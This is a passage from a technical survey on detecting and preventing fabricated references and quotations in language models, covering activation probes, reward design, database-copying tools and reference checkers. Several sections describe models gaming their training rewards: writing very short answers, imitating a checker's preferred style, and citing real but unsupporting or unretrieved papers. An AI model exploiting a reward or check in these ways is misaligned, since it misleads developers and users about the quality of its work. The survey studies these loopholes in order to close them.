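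$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

The probe learns the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error is often in a single token. In "born in 2002", for example, the last two digits might be the only part that is wrong.

A second version also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model, a technique called LoRA. The main comparison was with semantic entropy. That method writes ten alternative continuations from the point just before an entity, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

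| Detector | AUROC, general factual prompts | AUROC, prompts on medicine, law, biographies and citations | Invented entities caught at 10% false alarms, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.68 | 29% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.89 | 70% |
| Linear probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.93 | 78% |

Obeso and colleagues also asked the models directly whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination. This method had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 for short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones. Direct questions did better than that on Agrawal's references, probably because a title is short and can be judged on its own.

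Errors in the labels limit how far the scores can be trusted. In a test with 904 errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The results also pool citations with all other entities, so there is no figure for citations alone.

Fabricated citations often combine real names and titles incorrectly, which also makes them hard to detect. If a model attaches Ito and Brandt's names to Okafor and Lind's title, every entity in the reference exists. The labelling procedure sometimes caught such errors by marking a longer phrase, but Obeso and colleagues list them as a main limitation.

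These probes generalized to new material much better than the ones in the two earlier studies. They worked on medical questions absent from their training data, and even on mathematics, where there are no entities to invent. One likely reason is that they were trained on varied, long answers by the models themselves, whereas Naboulsi's general probe was trained on short statements that someone else had written. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

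A probe on one model's activations could also detect fabrications in another model's text, usually with an AUROC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its result on its own model's text. Someone without access to a commercial model's activations could therefore run its answers through an open model and read the probe there. The result also suggests that much of the signal isn't specific to the model that wrote the text. The second model may have learned the same facts, or both models' activations may reflect features that invented details tend to share.

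The LoRA version sometimes changed what the model wrote. When asked about collagen for knee arthritis, Llama 3.1 8B normally listed three studies with full references. With the LoRA weights, it cited studies in the text but wrote in the reference list that it couldn't find them. Obeso and colleagues saw such changes mainly when they only weakly constrained the model to keep its original behaviour, and they describe the changes as anecdotal.

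### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

A model can recognise a name without having learned the fact a user asks for. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found an example of this while tracing what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They broke the model's activity into *features*, internal patterns that respond to particular concepts.

Some of these features are active by default and promote the reply that the model can't answer. Other features suppress them when a question contains a familiar name. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but gives an apology instead of an answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name.

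The researchers then asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. For Karpathy, some of the features for known names and known answers were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

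The study supports a simple explanation in which the name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model then had to produce something, so it named a famous paper from the right field. This explanation is incomplete, because activating the features for unknown names was not enough to cause a refusal, and the interventions that did work had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity.

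This is a problem for the closed-book penalty proposed earlier, which would grow as the model's recognition signal weakened. For a request about Karpathy, the signal would be fairly strong and the penalty small, even though the model could not name a correct paper. A better signal would measure whether the model has learned the link between the author and the title. The probes trained on citations may come closer to measuring this, but they read the activations after the model has written both.

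### Citation markers when the source is in the prompt

When the prompt includes a document, a model often has to decide only whether to add a citation marker such as "[1]". In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied this decision in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model simple questions, each with a relevant or an irrelevant document, and told it to cite the document only if it used it.

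Their main technique was activation patching. They ran the model once on each document, copied some of the activations from one run into the other, and measured how much this shifted the model's choice between an opening bracket and a full stop. If copying one component's activations restores the bracket, that component helps produce the citation.

One example pairs the question "What is the capital of Uganda?" with a document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. Early layers detected that "Uganda" appeared in both, and later layers used that match to determine whether to cite. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. The model may therefore cite a document because it mentions the same thing as the question, whether or not the answer came from that document. This could easily produce an unsupported citation, for example to a document about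 Uganda that doesn't name the capital.

van Dort and Heuss then scaled the outputs of the most important components. Reducing them to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 spurious citations, with a small loss in correct answers. With only 13 cases, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Raising components to 120% restored more than 90% of missing citations.

Across the whole question set, scaling up the components produced more correct citations and more spurious ones, while scaling them down reduced both. The components thus mostly affect how often the model cites, much as a fixed penalty on the opening bracket does. On 6,808 harder questions with several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right set rose from 0.1% to 2.4%, but almost all answers still had the wrong set or the wrong format.

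### Agreement between models and the look of a reference

People who use a model through a company's interface usually see only its text. Naser's audit of ten models tested two signals that require only this text.

The first signal is agreement between models. Of the titles that only one model gave, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of titles from two models and 95.6% of titles from three or more. Repeating a prompt three times with a single model showed a similar pattern. Titles that appeared in only one run matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles that appeared in at least two.

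Agrawal's question about authors relies on this regularity, since learned references recur and invented ones vary. But the contrast between one model and several is probably exaggerated. Naser counted distinct title strings, so a real title that one model got slightly wrong would usually count as a separate title produced by only that model. Models from the same company also overlap heavily. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shared 54% of their combined titles, while most pairs of models shared 15% to 25%, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different companies.

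Filtering by agreement also discards real papers that only one model cites, which are likely to be the obscure ones. The published figures give the accuracy of the remaining references, but not the number of real references lost.

The second signal is the reference string itself. Naser trained a classifier on 27 features, such as the number of authors, the age of the work and the length of the journal's name. It had an AUROC of 0.876 without looking anything up. References labelled as hallucinated had slightly fewer authors than confirmed ones and contained "et al." less often (5% compared with 22%). When tested on references from a model left out of its training data, the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o mini.

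These figures leave some doubt about what the classifier detects. Its hallucinated class contained every reference with a match score below 80 out of 100, and 58.3% of those references scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references in that range, and it found that 71 were real. Most of the hallucinated class therefore seems to be real works with wrong or missing details. Author agreement was also worth up to 20 of the 100 points, so a badly written author list could both lower a reference's score and provide the signal the classifier used to flag it.

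The classifier also affects how to interpret Naboulsi's probe, whose AUROC was almost the same (0.886). The two figures come from different models and different labels, so they can't be compared directly, but they suggest that the wording of a reference can carry a lot of information about whether it is real. A model's activations also contain that wording. Testing a probe against a string classifier on the same references would show whether the probe adds anything. Naboulsi's difficulty control doesn't address this.

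### From a score to a decision

A program can act on a score by withholding the reference, showing it with a warning or looking it up, and each action needs a different threshold.

Obeso and colleagues tested withholding on short factual questions. The program stopped Llama 3.3 70B and replaced its answer with an abstention as soon as any token's score passed 0.5. The share of questions it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and the accuracy of those attempts rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers therefore fell from about 55% to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 21% to 10%. Obeso and colleagues consider the method too unreliable for production use.

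The next table shows the same kind of trade-off for references. It assumes a detector with an AUROC of 0.886 and 1,000 references, 200 of them fabricated. It also assumes that the scores of real and fabricated references follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true in practice.

| Threshold | Fabrications caught (of 200) | Real references lost (of 800) | Fabricated share of those left |
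|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 53 | 8 | 16% |
| Medium | 133 | 80 | 9% |
| Loose | 176 | 240 | 4% |

The detection rate in the medium row is close to what Obeso's linear probe achieved at the same false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common fabrications are. If only 20 of the 1,000 references were fabricated, the medium threshold would catch 13 of them and flag 98 real ones, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. A detector that helps with a weak model could therefore do more harm than good with a strong one that rarely fabricates.

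The right threshold for withholding a reference depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, by the same reasoning as Kalai and colleagues' penalties for wrong answers. If a fabricated reference does nine times as much harm as a missing real one, the program should withhold any reference with more than a 10% chance of being fabricated. A detector's score usually isn't a true probability, though, so the developer has to measure how often references with a given score turn out to be fabricated, and repeat the measurement when the model or the type of question changes.

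Warning readers about a reference does less harm than withholding it, because they can still check the reference. But readers may start ignoring warnings if most are false, as they would be in the case with 20 fabrications.

The threshold can be loosest when the program looks up each flagged reference, because a false alarm only adds a search. At the loose setting in the table, the program would look up 416 references instead of 1,000 and leave 24 fabrications unchecked. Naser suggests a similar arrangement in which the string classifier runs first, reducing lookups by an estimated 40% to 60%. However, that version treats the most suspicious references as fabricated without looking them up, which would discard some real works. Using the score only to decide what to check first would avoid this.

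Longer references are more likely to trigger false alarms. If a token-level probe treats the authors, title and journal as three separate entities, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, it will flag at least one entity in 27% of entirely correct references. A threshold chosen for single entities will therefore flag too many correct references.

Asking the model for another reference whenever the detector rejects one is also risky. Suppose the model knows no suitable work, so every attempt is a fabrication, and the detector catches 66% of fabrications, as it does at the medium threshold. If the attempts are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the first five will pass. The user would then receive a fabricated citation that appears to have been checked. After one or two rejections, the program should abstain or run a real search.

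## Training a model to quote exactly and to cite only what checks out

A detector leaves the model unchanged, so it has to catch the same kinds of mistake in every new answer. Training can make those mistakes rarer, but it takes thousands of scored answers, and people can't look up every quotation and reference in them. Most of the methods below therefore depend on an automatic check, and the model learns to produce whatever passes it.

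### Quote-Tuning

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to reproduce more of Wikipedia word for word, without having it in the prompt. Models have memorised a good deal of Wikipedia, and a program can easily check copied text. Their method, Quote-Tuning, scores an answer by the share of its 25-character strings that occur in Wikipedia. The strings overlap, so a 200-character answer contains 176 of them.

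Searching all of Wikipedia for each string would be slow, so the program uses a Bloom filter, which takes the same time per test however large Wikipedia is. The filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. For every 25-character string in Wikipedia, a few fixed formulas each pick a position in the row, and the program sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a string from an answer, the program applies the same formulas and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any bit is 0, the string isn't in Wikipedia. If all are 1, it almost certainly is, though other strings may have set the same bits by chance.

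Training then has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each of 20,000 questions that people had typed into Google.
2. The program looks for pairs of answers with similar lengths and clearly different scores. If several pairs qualify, it keeps the one with the highest average score. If none does, it drops the question.
3. The model learns to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, through a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

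DPO adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the other one, $\pi$ is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and $\pi_0$ is the probability it assigned before training. The bracket starts at zero and rises to log 4, or about 1.39, if training doubles the probability of $y_w$ and halves that of $y_l$. The constant $\beta$ sets how much a given change counts.

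The main tests used Llama 2 7B, which is several generations old. The table gives the average share of 25-character strings found in Wikipedia. The middle column gives the result when the untrained model writes 32 answers and a program picks the one with the most overlap.

| Task | Before training | Best of 32 answers | After Quote-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google questions | 34.9% | 50.4% | 54.5% |
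| Questions from a Reddit forum | 26.8% | 37.6% | 41.4% |
| Continuing a Wikipedia passage | 25.7% | 47.9% | 59.2% |

Telling the untrained model to use only information attributable to Wikipedia raised the first figure to just 36.2%. The model was trained only on the Google questions, but what it learned carried over to the Reddit ones.

Answer quality hardly changed on automatic measures. Overlap with the reference answers rose from 22.4 to 24.2 on the Google questions and fell from 18.8 to 18.3 on the Reddit ones. Scores on four general benchmarks fell by 0.7 to 1.6 points. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, although the training had rewarded only copying. In one example, the original model said LeBron James had won the most NBA MVP awards, while the trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, partly in Wikipedia's words.

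### Why overlap doesn't make a quotation genuine

A passage can score high without being an exact quotation. Suppose a model copies 200 characters from Wikipedia but leaves out "not " in the middle. The remaining 196 characters contain 172 25-character strings, and only the 24 that span the gap could be missing from Wikipedia. The passage scores at least 86%, far above the trained model's average, even though its meaning is reversed. Joining two unrelated 100-character passages also gives at least 86%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't distinguish many short copied pieces from a few long ones.

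The score also doesn't show who said the words. A Bloom filter doesn't record which article a string came from, and an article may itself be quoting someone. In the NBA example, the copied words had no quotation marks and no source, so a reader couldn't tell where the copying began. If a model attributed a Wikipedia editor's sentence to a politician, the quotation would be fabricated, but its words would still pass the test.

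Overlap also doesn't show that the copied words support the claim. An article about a conspiracy theory has to state the theory, and a model that copied that statement without the rebuttal would score 100% on overlap.

### Later work on memorised text

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, trained models to copy less from memory, because such copying can infringe copyright or expose private information. They also used DPO, but the preferred text in each pair was a paraphrase and the rejected text was a memorised passage. This reduced unwanted copying but also made the models worse at quoting on request. When asked for the openings of well-known books and poems, Tülu 3 8B largely reproduced 28.0% of them before the training and 5.5% after.

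A second version added "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No" to the developer's standing instructions during training. With copying allowed, the model still recalled 27.5% of the openings. The test counted an opening as recalled if the overlap exceeded half, so even the recalled openings may contain misquotations.

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to teach Qwen2.5 models to link facts to their sources by continuing to train them on documents, each followed by its title. The models learned to name the source of passages they had memorised, but not of facts they had paraphrased. The researchers therefore added synthetic questions and answers that went from a title to the document's facts and from facts to the title. This raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points over training with appended titles alone.

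These models answer without searching, and constrained decoding limits their citations to titles in the collection. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, gave better answers than the Qwen models but less reliable citations.

### Rewarding answers that the evidence doesn't contradict

DPO, as used in Quote-Tuning, learns from a fixed set of answers collected before training, whereas reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with a very simple reward. A program retrieves passages from web pages collected for each prompt, and a second model compares them with the whole answer. The reward is 1 if the second model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

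The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training compares each reward $r$ with the rest of the group:

$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Answers with a positive $A$ become more probable. If seven of eight answers are wrong and one is "I don't know", the abstention gets an $A$ of about 2.6 and each wrong answer about −0.4. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt. A separate KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

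The table compares this with other ways of training Qwen3-8B. VeriScore is the share of an answer's claims that retrieved evidence supports. The last column is a score for general helpfulness, where higher is better.

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Imitating the most factual answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
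| DPO on factuality | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward from a judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Contradiction reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The model mostly dropped incorrect claims from its biographies. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, it mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and abstentions rose to 55.2%. The published accuracy figures imply that abstentions started at about 8% and that correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. This is a much better tradeoff than Obeso and colleagues got by using a probe to stop answers, which halved the number of right answers.

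None of these tests measured citations, and an answer with an invented reference can still earn a reward of 1. Few web pages state that a particular paper doesn't exist, so the retrieved evidence will rarely contradict the reference.

### When guessing, citing and abstaining pay

A reward for references has to set a value for abstaining as well as for right and wrong references. Suppose that a model reproduces a well-known reference correctly 95% of the time and guesses an obscure one correctly 10% of the time. The first figure is plausible for famous works, since *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 recalled computer-science references almost word for word once they had about 1,000 citations. The table gives the average reward for each choice under five rules:

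| Reward for right / wrong / abstaining | Cite the known work | Guess | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 / 0 (no checking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 / 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 / −1 / 0 | 0.90 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 1 / 0 / 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

If citations aren't checked, a model earns as much reward for guessing as for knowing, as happened with Naboulsi's surface judge. Under the second rule, a model that knows no suitable work still scores higher by guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue about exams.

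Under the third and fourth rules, the model cites the known work and withholds the guess, which is the desired result. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a search system trained on rewards like those in the third rule. If abstaining earns a reward of $a$, citing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above $a$, so the developer can choose how cautious the model should be by setting $a$. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same control in practice, with moderate values of $a$ reducing wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

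The last rule is close to the contradiction reward, which also gives 1 for "I don't know". Judged only by the rewards in this table, a model should always abstain, even about works it knows. The group comparison and the KL penalty prevent this. When a model is nearly always right, most groups contain only correct answers, so comparing them doesn't push the model toward abstaining. When Chen and colleagues made the KL penalty too weak, the model exploited the reward by writing very short answers with little information.

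### Rewarding verified references directly

Two systems from August and September 2026 base part of the reward on the references, as Goyal's did. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write peer reviews of machine-learning papers. The model can search an index of 593,092 computer-science preprints, and a program checks every reference in the finished review against the search log. If any reference's title and identifier don't match a paper that the search returned, the whole review gets a reward of −1.

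The average score on this check rose from −0.82 to 0.86. If a clean review scores 1 and any other review scores −1, the share of clean reviews rose from about 9% to 93%. With the same search tool but no such training, GPT-5.2 scored −0.46, Gemini 3.1 Pro −0.66 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 −0.78. These negative scores probably overstate fabrication, because a real paper that the model recalls from memory also fails the check.

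The model learned to match its in-text citations to its reference list within the first 100 training steps, but the score for real references kept improving for most of the 800-step run. Su and colleagues still saw occasional fabricated citations. The reward also penalises padding and typically calls for two to five references, so the model has no good way to abstain when it finds nothing relevant.

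A stricter approach rewards a model only for finding the right paper. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed one citation from a passage and asked a model to find the missing paper through a search engine. The reward was 1 if the model selected the paper the author had cited and 0 otherwise. After training on only 350 passages, Qwen3-4B found the right paper for 59.8% of 299 new passages, up from 49.4%. GPT-5.4 mini scored 63.7%, and Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model, scored 72.0%.

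The model can select only papers that the search has returned, so it can't invent one. It can still choose the wrong paper or choose none. Some papers counted as wrong may support the passage just as well as the correct one, but the reward treats them the same as irrelevant ones. Abstaining also earns 0, as in the second row of the reward table, and neither team reports a change in how often its model abstains.

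### Satisfying the checker with real works

If the check only confirms that a cited paper exists, a model can get the full reward by citing any famous paper for any claim. Training would then replace fabricated citations with citations to real papers that don't support the claim.

An existence check can also penalise real references that its index lacks. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) checked the same 400 answers about Ukrainian law against two versions of an index built from court decisions. With the smaller version, 15–21% of the citations appeared to be invented, compared with 0.1–1.1% with the larger one. A separate check of 54 citations that the smaller version had flagged in another system's answers found that all were real. A model trained to pass a check against the smaller index would learn to cite statutes that courts cite often, whether or not they applied.

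Ovcharov also made training pairs by corrupting citations, and a small model learned to pick the correct version 99.7% of the time. Many of the pairs were easy to tell apart without legal knowledge. About a quarter of the corrupted citations had article numbers between 9000 and 9999, which no Ukrainian code contains, and about half attached an article number to an unrelated code.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (*HERALD*, 2026) looked for such loopholes before training. They took finished answers from search systems, changed one thing in each and recalculated the reward. The reward always penalised a made-up passage number. But when they replaced a citation with a real passage that the system had never retrieved, the new answer scored at least as well as the original in 4.3% of cases. When they tried up to eight replacements and kept the highest-scoring one, this rose to 6.7%.

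A larger penalty for citing unretrieved passages closed the loophole on all 593 questions tested. Adding other kinds of penalties reopened it in 3.4% of cases, because swapping the citation sometimes removed one of those penalties. In a training comparison, citation precision was 2.0 points higher with the repaired reward. But only 18 of 58,368 training answers triggered the loophole check, and the trained model didn't cite unretrieved passages less often, so the gain may have come from chance differences between the two training runs.

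A retrieved passage can still be irrelevant, so other developers have added a test of whether it supports the claim. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a reward that first checks whether each citation leads to a stored passage. A judge model then rates whether the passages cited for a claim support it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and whether they are relevant. The judge also checks whether any uncited claim needs a citation, so the model being trained can't avoid the test by leaving citations out.

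The weight given to each part of the citation reward matters. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) gives 60% to support and relevance and 40% to format, so well-formatted citations that support nothing could still earn 40% of the reward. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) sets a penalty of 10 for a citation number that matches none of the supplied passages and 5 for a wrong citation. *To Answer or to Abstain* adds a penalty for irrelevant citations, because a model could otherwise cite every document it retrieved on the chance that one supports the claim. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) also requires the supported facts to connect to the final answer, which excludes facts that are true but irrelevant.

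*WisPaper* (2025), an academic search tool that judges whether a paper meets a user's criteria, uses the most direct reward for exact quotation. The reward severely penalizes the tool if the evidence it quotes isn't an exact substring of the paper, so it penalizes a missing "not" that Quote-Tuning's score would tolerate. A separate part of the reward compares the tool's verdict with an expert's, so an exact but irrelevant quotation is not enough.

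Most of these support tests rely on another model's judgement, which training can also exploit. When Chen and colleagues replaced their yes-or-no reward with a 0-to-10 factuality rating from the same checking model, the trained model learned to write in the style that the checker rated more highly.

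## Copying references from a database, and checking them afterwards

Training makes a correct reference more likely, but the model still writes it one token at a time. Instead, the model can choose a source and give its record number or some other pointer, and a program can copy the authors, title and year from a database. Like constrained decoding, this limits the reference to text that exists, but the program writes the reference instead of the model.

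### One request, from search to inserted reference

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, describes such a system for DBLP, a bibliography of over 6 million computer-science publications. Suppose a researcher's draft contains the note "Okafor's flood model, 2019", an invented example. The request goes through these steps:

1. The model sends the database a search with the surname, the topic and the year.
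2. The database returns matching records, each with its own key, such as "conf/hydro/OkaforL19".
3. The model picks a record and sends back its key, with a short label for use in the draft, such as "okafor2019".
4. A program fetches the record from DBLP, replaces DBLP's label with the new one and adds the record to a collection. If the key doesn't exist, the model gets an error message and can try again.
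5. At the end, the program writes the collection to a file and tells the model only where the file is.

The model reads authors and titles in the search results but writes none of them into the file. It adds each record as soon as it finds it, so it doesn't have to recall a key from much earlier in the conversation. A mistyped key is easier to catch than a mistyped surname because it will usually cause an error. But the model can still pick the wrong record in step 3, and the program will then accurately copy the details of the wrong paper.

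Szeider calls this design "unmediated" and tested it using deliberately vague descriptions of 104 papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The test ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three setups: with web search alone, with DBLP search but writing the entries itself, and with DBLP search and direct copying. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Result | Web search | DBLP search, model writes | DBLP search, program copies |
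|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Details missing | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Authors missing | 4.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Details wrong | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With web search, the model sometimes changed an unfamiliar name to a more common one, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". DBLP search stopped such errors even when the model wrote the entries. Direct copying mainly prevented the model from leaving out the DOI, volume or page numbers, as it often had. The zeros in the last column follow from the design, because DBLP also supplied the answer key. A mistake in DBLP's own records would therefore have counted as correct.

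The methods returned the wrong paper at similar rates. Szeider attributes these errors to ambiguous descriptions. "Chaki ieee25", for example, fits several papers, and the model could not ask which one the researcher meant. About 16% of the entries that the unmediated system returned were for the wrong paper, and a database lookup would confirm all of these as real.

### Where models with web search go wrong

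Rao and Callison-Burch gave their models a much easier search, because each request included the paper's title and its first one or two authors. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash searched the web for 97.4% of the papers. The table gives the share of correct values for most fields, pooled across the three models. The popular papers are highly cited ones from 2010 to 2022, and the recent ones are from 2025 and 2026.

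| Field | All papers | Popular papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 91.1% | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 67.0% |
| Venue | 87.6% | 97.4% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 59.3% |

The request already included the title and first author, so these two rows barely measure the models' ability to find information. Most title errors were small formatting differences. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname to match, author accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. A third of the entries that failed only this stricter test had shortened author lists.

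These models left out fields far more often than they invented them. Of all the fields, 10.1% were missing, 1.8% had no traceable source, 3.5% were partly right and 1.0% came from a different paper. Of the 1,372 entries with an error, 895 had only one or two faulty fields. Complete mix-ups with another paper were rare, with only 14 entries having three or more fields from another work.

Rao and Callison-Burch's explanation is that models often write the details from memory even after finding the right paper. This is an inference, because the companies' search tools don't show whether a model copied a field or recalled it. Search quality probably matters too. On recent papers, Gemini got 83.4% of fields right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude.

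### Adding a database tool

Rao and Callison-Burch then gave the models a program called clibib. It retrieves a paper's deposited record without using a model, by sending a DOI or another identifier to a server that runs software from Zotero, a reference manager.

In a one-step version, the model searched for the paper's DOI, called clibib and wrote the final entry, all in one process. Gemini could not take part because Google's interface didn't allow its search and an outside tool in the same request. In a two-step version, a program looked up the record after the model had written its ordinary entry. The model then merged the two, with instructions to prefer the database's values. These are the shares of correct fields:

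| Model | Web search only | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | – | 94.9% |

The two-step version raised the share of entirely correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%. It also introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been correct, compared with 4.8% for the one-step version. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a model does better when it doesn't have to search and revise at the same time.

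The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the two versions also differed in how the paper was identified. The model had to find the DOI in the one-step version, while the program in the two-step version started from the URL or DOI in the test's own data, which a user with only a title wouldn't have. With GPT-5, the one-step version corrected 15.1% of the details that came from another paper, and the two-step version corrected 57.1%. A correct identifier would produce that kind of improvement, so the one-step results are a better guide to ordinary use. In that version, GPT-5 got 69.2% of entries entirely right, up from 46.1%, and Claude got 70.4%, up from 53.0%.

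The answer key may also have biased the results, since much of it came from the same server as clibib's records. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated the analysis on the three subject areas for which they had also consulted a second database, and the two-step gain was slightly larger there. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the second database contained only 22 of the 250 quantum-computing papers they had first sampled.

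A weakness of both versions compared with Szeider's design is that the model still writes the final entry. Even with the right identifier supplied, more than a fifth of the two-step entries contained an error. Some of these errors came from gaps in the databases. In the one-step version, 11.1% of lookups found nothing, rising to 14.7% for recent papers, where the models most needed help.

### Copying passages instead of records

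Anthropic's Citations feature divides the work of quoting in the same way. A developer supplies documents along with a question. The model indicates which passage supports a statement in its answer, and the software extracts the text of that passage from the documents.

In the earlier example about bridges, a model could drop "urgent" while copying "12 needed urgent repairs". Extraction prevents that because the program returns the sentence exactly as it appears in the document. The model can still point to the wrong sentence, or write "most bridges were unsafe" and attach a sentence that doesn't support that claim. Any quotations in the model's own part of the answer also still need checking, because the model generates them instead of having the program extract them.

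A careful research assistant would need both a DBLP record and an extracted passage. The record gives a correct reference, but the model may never have read the paper. The passage lets a reader compare the claim with its evidence.

### Checking a finished reference list

Most reference lists don't come from systems that copy references from a database, so someone has to check them afterwards. Li and colleagues' checker, CiteTracer, searches databases and the web, but this is only one stage of its work.

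If the input is a PDF, the checker first has to find the references. Text-recognition software marks each block of text. A language model then compares the block with an image of the page, divides it into fields and joins references that run across a column or page break. Mistakes at this stage later look like mistakes in the reference. Fixed rules alone extracted 85.6% of author lists correctly, and this rose to 98.2% when a language model reread the recognised text.

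A program then compares each field with the records from the search, ignoring differences in capital letters, punctuation and known abbreviations. If every field matches one record, the reference passes. Otherwise, a language model decides whether the remaining differences are harmless, such as initials in place of first names. A judge model then makes the final decision. There are three judges, which specialise in valid, uncertain and hallucinated references.

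CiteTracer marks a reference as uncertain when the evidence is missing rather than contradictory. For example, if a reference gives the pages as 100–112 but a database lists them as 210–225, CiteTracer reports an error. If no database lists any pages, it marks the reference as uncertain. When Li and colleagues replaced the three specialist judges with one general judge, the F1 score for uncertain references, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 95.8 to 20.8.

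### Accuracy and false alarms

Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on real references and on copies in which they had changed one field. Their word "hallucinated" covers any error that a source contradicts, so it includes corrupted references as well as fabricated ones. The table compares CiteTracer with GPT-5.5 and two existing checkers:

| Checker | Input | Real references called hallucinated | Altered references caught |
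|---|---|---|---|
| CiteTracer | BibTeX | 34 of 1,023 (3.3%) | 99.8% |
| CiteTracer | PDF | 69 of 1,015 (6.8%) | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | BibTeX | 60 of 1,023 (5.9%) | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | PDF | 50 of 1,015 (4.9%) | 90.0% |
| Hallucinator | BibTeX | 31 of 1,023 (3.0%) | 24.5% |
| GPTZero | PDF | 372 of 1,001 (37.2%) | 67.5% |

CiteTracer missed almost nothing, but on PDFs it raised more false alarms than GPT-5.5 did. Hallucinator, an open-source tool, missed most of the altered references because it relies on the title and authors.

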